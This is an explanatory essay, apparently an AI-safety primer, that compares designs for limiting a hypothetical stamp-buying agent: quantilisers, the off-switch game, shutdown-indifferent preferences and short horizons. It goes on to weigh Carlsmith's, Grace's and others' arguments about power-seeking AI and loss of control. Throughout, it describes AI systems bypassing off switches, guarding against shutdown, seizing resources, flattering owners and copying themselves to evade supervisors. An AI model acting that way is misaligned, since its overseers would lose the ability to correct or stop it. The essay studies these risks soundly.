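| Polite emails | 6,000 | 0 | 14.99% | 99.9% |
| Stolen card numbers | 170,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Malicious software | 90 billion | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |

The ordinary collector's expected harm is 1.1, with 0.1 from the stolen cards and 1 from the software. The quantiliser's expected harm is 11, ten times as much, because all the harmful plans are in the top tenth. Its expected haul is about 7,100 stamps, compared with the collector's 1,800. A maximiser would get 90 billion stamps and do a billion units of harm.

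The owner can't demand much more without losing the protection. At $q = 0.0001$, the top of the distribution consists almost entirely of orders with stolen cards, so the device would nearly always use stolen cards. The guarantee also depends on how rare harmful actions are in the distribution. If one collector in a thousand would release the malicious software, the quantiliser would do so one time in a hundred.

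Repeated decisions weaken it further. If the device quantilises each step separately, the factor of ten can apply at every step, and a disaster that takes three unusual steps in a row can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes that costs are independent.

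Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score on the objective. Suppose 90% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the highest-scoring 10% have a hidden harm of 900. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the person's behaviour looks safe. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ picks only from the harmful tenth and does 900 of hidden harm every time. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, they can offset arbitrarily large harms in the average, and the guarantee fails.

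Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the stated objective was misleading. In one, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the objective rewarded leaning forwards, so an agent trained to maximise it leaned and fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximising agents on the true goal in all three tasks. Compared with simple imitation of the human players, the quantiliser with $q=0.01$ did much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in pinball and in the third task, which involved a car between two hills.

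MIRI suggests that a quantiliser will probably not build a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. In 2015 it was safe to assume that people would very rarely do this. Today many people would start a task by handing it to an AI agent, so a distribution based on their behaviour would include delegation as an ordinary option.

Quantilisers still rank actions by an objective that may be wrong. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function to maximise. The stamp device, for example, might accept a target from the collector and use separate safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet it. The collector would then have to state those criteria, a requirement the quantiliser was designed to avoid.

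### A device that isn't sure what its owner wants

Russell proposes changing the objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the proposal's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

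In the game, the machine is choosing whether to take an action whose value to the person is $U$. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Suppose the stamp device is choosing whether to place a large order. It assigns an 80% chance to the order being worth 10 to the collector and a 20% chance to it being worth −30, perhaps because he needs the money for something else. The collector knows which value is correct.

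| The device's choice | Order worth 10 (80%) | Order worth −30 (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0, because he switches it off | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the device can learn from the collector's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The machine doesn't have to value its off switch for its own sake. It would have no similar reason to let lightning switch it off, because whether lightning strikes doesn't depend on whether the plan is good.

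The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If it gives the bad case a 0.1% chance, acting at once is worth 9.96 and waiting is worth 9.99. If the delay lowered the value of waiting by 0.1, the machine would act without asking.

Human mistakes make this worse. Suppose the collector wrongly rejects a good order 5% of the time. With the original 20% chance of a bad order, waiting is still worth 7.6, against 2 for bypassing the switch. If the chance of a bad order is 0.1%, waiting is worth 9.49 against 9.96, so the device will bypass the switch. In this example, it defers only if it puts the chance of a bad order above about 1.6%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tension, in which a machine that is too sure of what people want, and knows they are irrational, has less reason to defer, while one that is too unsure is of little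 use. Sometimes bypassing the switch is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off.

The machine's uncertainty can therefore run out, which matters mainly if it becomes certain of something false. Suppose the designer allowed for only two possibilities, that the collector wants as many stamps as possible or as many *rare* stamps as possible. After watching him for a year, the device is almost sure of the first. When he rushes to the switch to stop the malicious software, neither possibility explains his behaviour well, so the device may conclude that he is making a mistake and treat him much as the car treats the toddler.

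Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a further limit of their game: the machine can learn about the person's preferences only by waiting for the person to decide whether to switch it off. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Their model also covers only a single decision.

### A device that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's proposal uses the preferential gaps described earlier. He wants to train agents that have preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. Whether the stamp device ran until June or December, it would prefer more stamps to fewer. But it would have no preference between stopping in June and stopping in December, however many stamps it had on each date.

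Suppose the device has a 50% chance of being shut down in June, but can cut that to 1% by spending some of its budget on guarding its off switch.

| Choice | Stamps if it stops in June | Stamps if it stops in December | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Guard the switch | 900 | 2,900 | 2,880 |

A maximiser guards the switch, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because it compares the columns separately. Guarding the switch would leave it with fewer stamps whichever month it stops, and it gives no weight to the higher chance of reaching December. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be unsure what people want or to trust their judgement. As we saw, an agent with such gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps if it follows a suitable policy.

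In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train this in small grid worlds, where an agent collected coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. They scored each run against the best possible result for a run of that length, and reduced the reward when the agent repeatedly chose the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. The experiment supports the training method, but because the agents were very simple, we can't tell from it whether a language agent would learn the same gap or just a habit of varying its behaviour.

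The gap removes a reason for the agent to resist shutdown, but doesn't give it a reason to cooperate. If blocking the switch doesn't reduce the number of stamps, the agent has no preference against blocking it. If taking over the building that contains the switch also brings in more stamps by June, the agent will do so. Nothing restrains the agent while it runs, so a device with this gap would still release the malicious software in its first week, and the collector would have to notice in time to stop it.

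### A device that looks one step ahead

Many of the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists pay off late, so a system that cares only about the near future has less use for them. Bengio and colleagues mention a short planning horizon as one way to limit dangerous plans. The discount factor $\gamma$ from the earlier formula for sequences of decisions shows the effect. Suppose taking over a printing works costs 1 now and brings in 10 at every step, starting 20 steps from now. Its value is

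$$-1 + \frac{10\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

This is about 11 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the device carries out the plan, and almost exactly −1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so it does not. The plan becomes worthwhile when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

In the extreme case, the device scores only the immediate result of its next packet. No stamp can arrive that quickly, so every packet scores the same and the device has no basis for choosing between them. To make it useful, the collector would have to score something immediate, such as his own approval of each packet. The device would not resist being switched off afterwards, because nothing after the next packet affects its score. For the same reason, it would not save money for next month or avoid damage that appears tomorrow. It would also flatter the collector if flattery won more approval than honest work.

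A device with a short horizon can still help carry out a long plan. If the collector approves each packet according to how much he thinks it will help by December, the device will take part in a year-long plan, using the collector's foresight. That is safer than Hay's original, because the collector has to understand and approve each step. It stops being safer if he hands the approval over to a program that predicts the number of stamps in December, because that program then supplies the long horizon. A language model trained to predict the next word also has a very short objective, but it can write out a year-long plan. Veedrac's imaginary model was limited in the same way, and the program it wrote could keep running after the model had finished its answer.

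### What the owner gives up

None of these changes is free, and their costs take different forms.

| Change | What the collector loses | When he loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The time it takes to check and carry out each plan | Decisions are fast or numerous |
| Separate services | The convenience of giving one instruction | The task needs close coordination |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Harmless actions that it blocks | The evidence fits many theories |
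| Quantiliser | Everything beyond the best of what people already do | The task needs a new kind of solution |
| Uncertain objective | Time spent waiting for his approval | The device has many options |
| Gaps about when to stop | Effort to keep itself running | Accidents could interrupt the work |
| Short horizon | The device's ability to plan ahead | Results take months |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to measure how a machine's uncertainty about its objective affects its value. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less valuable, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A designer therefore can't make a machine safer just by adding uncertainty.

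Thornley's change seems to reduce the device's usefulness least, since it can still plan and act at full strength. But a device that won't use any resources to avoid shutdown won't use any to avoid a power cut either, unless its designers find a way to make it treat the two differently. The change also does the least to prevent harm before shutdown. Restricting the device to giving advice prevents much more harm, provided somebody competent reads the advice, but it removes most of the reasons to buy an agent.

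Owners can combine several of these changes, for example by having a predictor check a quantiliser's proposals. The drawbacks would then add up, and they fall on the owner, while most victims of the malicious software are strangers. A purely self-interested owner will therefore choose less safety than everyone else would want. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical solutions can't deal with the risks alone, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

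## Which arguments for AI risk depend on this picture?

Some arguments for AI risk need a strict maximiser, others need only a system that plans towards goals some of the time, and several don't need the AI to have goals at all. Whether a change to the loop is worth making therefore depends on which danger the owner wants to avoid. For example, a stamp device that only gives advice won't take over a printing works, but it can still advise a thief.

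### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an unusually explicit version of the argument about planning systems. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
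- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

"Awareness" here refers to what a system's model covers, not to consciousness. AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

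Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | What it assumes about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can build systems with all three properties at a reasonable cost | 65% | It can plan towards goals with a broad model of the world |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Such planning is useful, or hard to avoid |
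| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | It tends to notice when power would help, and to act on this |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | It does so in situations it actually meets |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | It, or many systems together, can overcome human resistance |
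| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Its goals won't happen to produce a good future |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considers the numbers rough, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Where planning is enough

The first premise assumes the whole loop, with a world model, objectives, a way of choosing plans and a way of acting on them. But Carlsmith says he wants to avoid relying on utility maximisation. He doesn't assume that the system stores an objective function, keeps the same objectives in all circumstances or plans all the time. A system that has an objective only after somebody gives it a task can still be an agentic planner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could therefore qualify, even though METR found no sign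 of a plan beyond the tests.

To meet Carlsmith's standard, a system has to be close enough to a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco for similar predictions to work. The twitching robot doesn't meet this standard, so Shah's objection to the coherence argument doesn't affect Carlsmith's argument.

The second premise depends mostly on how useful planning is. Carlsmith thinks many valuable tasks, such as running a company or a series of experiments, require it. He would be very reassured if planners turned out to have no special advantage at such tasks. He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task. For example, self-driving cars in 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

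Planning could also come from a combination of parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the work. No single system has the objective of running the company, but together they plan. Drexler's services have the same weakness, although here the designers intend the combined system to plan.

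The third premise relies most heavily on the picture. Suppose a program controls an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to town A but not town B. This is harmful, but engineers can correct it. If the program also breaks into other computers to improve its planning, or stops the engineers from taking back control, it is seeking power. Carlsmith hypothesises that a strategically aware planner with a faulty objective will, by default, seek power in at least some situations.

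A planner that isn't a strict maximiser might never consider plans to gain power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and says it would be great news, but thinks it would be delicate to achieve. The grid program would have to understand that power would serve its objective and still consistently ignore this. If it could generate 1,000 plans that involve seizing control, and training removed 99% of them from consideration, the remaining ten might still include the highest-scoring plan overall.

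One objection is that most people make plans but don't seem very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that their interest depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This supports the claim that planners seek power when it is easy to get. It is less helpful for predicting what they would do to other people to get it, which is the part Thorstad disputes.

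The fourth and fifth premises are mostly about society. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so developers, insurers and governments would have strong reasons to prevent it, and they would probably get warning from smaller failures first. Whether the problem then grew would depend partly on computer security and on how many factories and laboratories could run without people. Strict maximisation would matter here too, because a maximiser keeps acquiring power as long as more power raises its expected score, while a planner with a modest goal might stop. But Carlsmith counts the combined power-seeking of all such systems, so no single one has to take over the world.

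The last premise is about value. Carlsmith is concerned that people could lose control without having chosen to. He doesn't claim that people have a permanent right to rule over machines, and he thinks that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right.

His argument therefore needs goal-directed planning at several points but never strict maximisation. Without maximisation, though, the third premise is less certain. Lowering its probability from 40% to 10%, while keeping his other numbers, would reduce the total to about 1.3%.

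Carlsmith also sketches a version that doesn't mention plans or objectives. Suppose a system reliably brings about some result in many complicated situations, and we expect this behaviour to carry over to a new situation where power would help. We should then expect the system to seek power there. He finds this argument weaker, particularly if developers trained the system to get the result *without* visibly seeking power, because that restraint might carry over as well.

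### When "goal-directed" changes its meaning

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* gives a shorter argument in three steps: at least some superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; the outcomes those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction; and if most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The argument assumes that people build superhuman AI and make no special effort to reduce the risk.

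AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Even a thermostat might meet this definition. The second step requires much more than this, because it assumes that most goals give a system reasons to seek power and extend its reach across the world.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines this gap and agrees that the second step works for many utility maximisers. For example, one person might want everything to be red and another might want everything to be a cube. If there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share, even though they seem able to cooperate by making everything a red cube. A maximiser with almost any goal that uses resources has the same reason to take resources from people.

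She calls systems that push towards goals without being maximisers "pseudo-agents". Exact maximisation requires too much computation, so every real goal-directed system, including a person, is a pseudo-agent. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Near the thermostat end, she imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but nobody should expect it to discover strange new ways of doing so.

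The first step is plausible for pseudo-agents and the second for systems close to maximisers, but the argument needs both steps to hold for the same systems. Grace doubts that economic pressure will favour the dangerous systems close to maximisers. If maximisers often do things their owners hate, buyers have reason to prefer less zealous systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which are weakly goal-directed and probably more valuable than they would be if they zealously optimised for something. Grace accepts that buyers may still choose more agency than is good for everyone, because some of the harm falls on others.

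*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that the first general AI systems people build may be pseudo-agents, but superintelligent systems won't be. That requires something to push systems from pseudo-agency towards maximising an objective. One candidate is the self-correction that Grace described in her defence of coherence arguments. According to *Agents are dangerous*, this becomes possible once an agent learns to model itself.

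Even an agent that wanted to become more coherent might not succeed. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. It now prefers pears to apples, apples to bananas, and bananas to oranges, which it values the same as pears, so its preferences still go in a circle. She suspects that repairs usually help more than this one. Her robot that follows rules for tidying a house wouldn't attempt any repairs, because none of its rules is about itself.

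Grace also questions whether slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic. Image generators trained on many photographs rarely leave the nose out of a face, an omission that would ruin it. Similarly, a system that learned human values from many examples might get them slightly wrong without omitting any. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns objectives that leave something out entirely. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have learned the values, since its real goals could be almost anything.

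### Does the case for concern need maximisers?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think that expected-utility maximisers were always a distraction. They point out that humans pursue goals and seek power without a single fixed utility function. They also expect competition to favour systems that gain influence, whatever their internal structure. Trained systems might have many partial motives, each active in different situations, and would still be dangerous if enough of those motives led them to seek power.

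Carlsmith's argument shows that this position is consistent, but its defenders can't derive power-seeking from the mathematics of maximisation. Grace's objection shows that they need evidence, such as the Hugging Face attack, about how strongly and how widely real systems pursue their goals.

Another question to ask about a system is whether it commits to its plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions involve a commitment that desires don't. A desire for a fizzy drink only inclines a person to buy one, while an intention to buy one settles the matter until there is a reason to reconsider. A system might therefore have a good world model and rank outcomes without committing to a plan. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to lack this kind of commitment when it wrote that it should measure each block several times and then didn't.

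Agents also differ in how consistently they act on their beliefs and goals, and in how much of the world those beliefs and goals cover. A thermostat can be perfectly consistent about one temperature, while a person is much less consistent but can think about banks, governments and power stations. Perfect consistency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be dangerous. *Agents are dangerous* emphasises how much of the world an agent can consider, noting that what an agent with general-purpose search can optimise is limited only by its world model.

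### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by defining intelligence as prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online supplement to their book, they call anything intelligent if it predicts what will happen and steers towards particular outcomes, however it works inside. They compare intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have little in common inside, but both convert other forms of energy into motion.

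They separate the two because there is a standard for good prediction that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue. If developers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to the right answer, an honest report earns $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average. Claiming to be certain earns 0.8, so the model learns to exaggerate. If they reward it with the logarithm of that probability instead, reporting $q$ earns

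$$0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

The expected score is highest at $q = 0.8$, where it is −0.50. Reporting 90% gives −0.54, and claiming certainty gives minus infinity. Logarithms also give the same total whether the model predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Models that improve on this measure will tend to agree with one another, because they are all predicting the same world.

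Steering has no such common standard. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that making an AI more capable will improve its predictions but won't automatically make it aim for what people consider good. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but it adds the claim that developers have a reliable score for accuracy during training and none for good goals.

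The definition doesn't require maximisation, though the explanation uses the idea loosely. The explanation cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as showing that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilities and a utility function. Thornley's collector, who has no exchange rate between stamps and coins, is a counterexample to that reading of the theorem. But the collector still predicts and steers, so the division into those two kinds of work still applies.

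Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is broad enough to include the stock market, which predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers games towards checkmate. Neither is likely to seize infrastructure, so the definition alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Their argument also depends on the claim that training for long and difficult tasks produces systems that persistently steer towards outcomes in the wider world and overcome obstacles in their way.

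### What the abstraction offers, and what it costs

These authors describe AI in little detail partly because they don't know how advanced AI will work. Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to use particular algorithms, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to think of "artificial consciousness". Their arguments can therefore apply to systems nobody has designed yet, and don't fail if machines turn out to have no experiences.

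However, a description that fits many designs gives little information about any one of them. Carlsmith noted that a system like GPT-3, an early language model, might do something like planning as it produced text, and that its output might not show whether it did. He considers confusion about such abstractions one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. Setting consciousness aside also leaves out a moral question. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern, in which case containing or retraining them could wrong them, even if it kept people safe.

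With the sparse description, people can also answer the charge that they are projecting human ambition onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, has argued that intelligence doesn't have to come with a wish to conquer. Carlsmith responds that his argument is based on power being useful for pursuing objectives, which doesn't require ambition or hatred, and not on the fact that humans seek power.

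This removes human emotions from the argument but leaves some human assumptions. Carlsmith takes human planning as his model and then asks which machines resemble it. He distinguishes writing a plan from planning, to try to prevent the assumption that a machine that writes a good business plan must have thought about the business as a person would. A system that writes a plan on request, without choosing its words to promote any objective of its own, is not an agentic planner.

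The abstraction is perhaps most attractive because it seems to predict behaviour when nobody knows the goal. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith all use it in this way. But unless the goals in question are fairly specific, the prediction is only a tendency. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver some milk as quickly as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay it. (Its designer would still have to define "quickly". If the agent measured the delay by its owner's watch, it might smash the watch.)

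The prediction also depends on the agent's situation. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay by Carlsmith, divides the conditions for an attempted takeover into three groups: the system's ability to plan towards goals, the content of its motives, and its incentives. An attempt is rational only if the system sees a realistic chance of success. Carlsmith is fairly confident that the first two groups of conditions, or something close to them, will hold by default, but less confident about incentives. The classic argument often supposes a system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily, which makes its incentives much simpler to predict. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power also suggests that the agent's situation matters.

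### Arguments that don't need the AI to have a goal

Other arguments for AI risk put the objective somewhere else, or don't involve one.

| Source of harm | Where the objective comes from | Would removing the AI's ability to plan and act prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person with harmful aims | Partly, since advice can be enough |
| An ordinary software accident | There may not be one | Only if the software could no longer affect anything |
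| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, governments and other institutions | Partly, since AI tools can also replace people |

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and often makes the final decision. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats malicious use as a separate category. According to Computer Weekly, this category covers cyberattacks, manipulation and the effects of AI-generated content. A perfectly obedient system could make this risk worse, because it would carry out a criminal's instructions as faithfully as anyone else's.

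Ordinary software can do harm without having anything like a goal. If a hospital program confuses milligrams with micrograms and recommends a thousand times the right dose, patients could die, but the program won't hide the mistake or prevent anyone from fixing it. Carlsmith gives the similar example of a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up even though the contamination isn't trying to spread. He thinks such harm is less likely to become an existential catastrophe, because people can usually notice it and respond without facing an intelligent opponent.

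Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers, and after automation it gets 80% from a few AI companies. It could then ignore the workers with much less risk to its revenue.

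This argument doesn't need a maximising machine, but it does need institutions to keep pursuing profit, revenue or security as they depend less on people. Something like the loop may therefore reappear at the level of a company or a state. AI Impacts raises a related question about its own argument. If it seems to apply to corporations too, why aren't they already an existential risk? Carlsmith answers that human abilities still limit corporations, and human values still guide them in important ways. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens as those limits weaken.

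AI Impacts also describes a gradual route to catastrophe, in which AI systems accumulate resources until they control the future. This route depends on the systems having bad goals of their own. Evidence that they lack such goals would therefore weaken this argument, but it would do little to answer the one made by Kulveit and colleagues.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

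The International AI Safety Report 2026 also discusses loss of control. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists consider autonomous systems particularly risky because it is harder for people to intervene and limit the damage. They find that systems have become better at operating autonomously and that a risk of loss of control remains. The report classifies effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy separately, as systemic risks.

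In this account, the concern is that an AI acts autonomously and is hard to stop, so it needs the loop but not a maximiser. Suppose a purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a minute and its supervisor takes five minutes to notice a mistake. It will place 5,000 bad orders even if it stops as soon as she tells it to. A power-seeking agent would add a different problem, because it might copy itself to another computer before she could stop it. A faster alarm would help with both problems, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that was trying to avoid detection.

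The difference also matters for regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both ask developers to assess the risk of losing control, but definitions of "loss of control" vary widely. A broad definition could include the purchasing agent's mistake, while a narrow one might cover only systems that people can't bring back under control.
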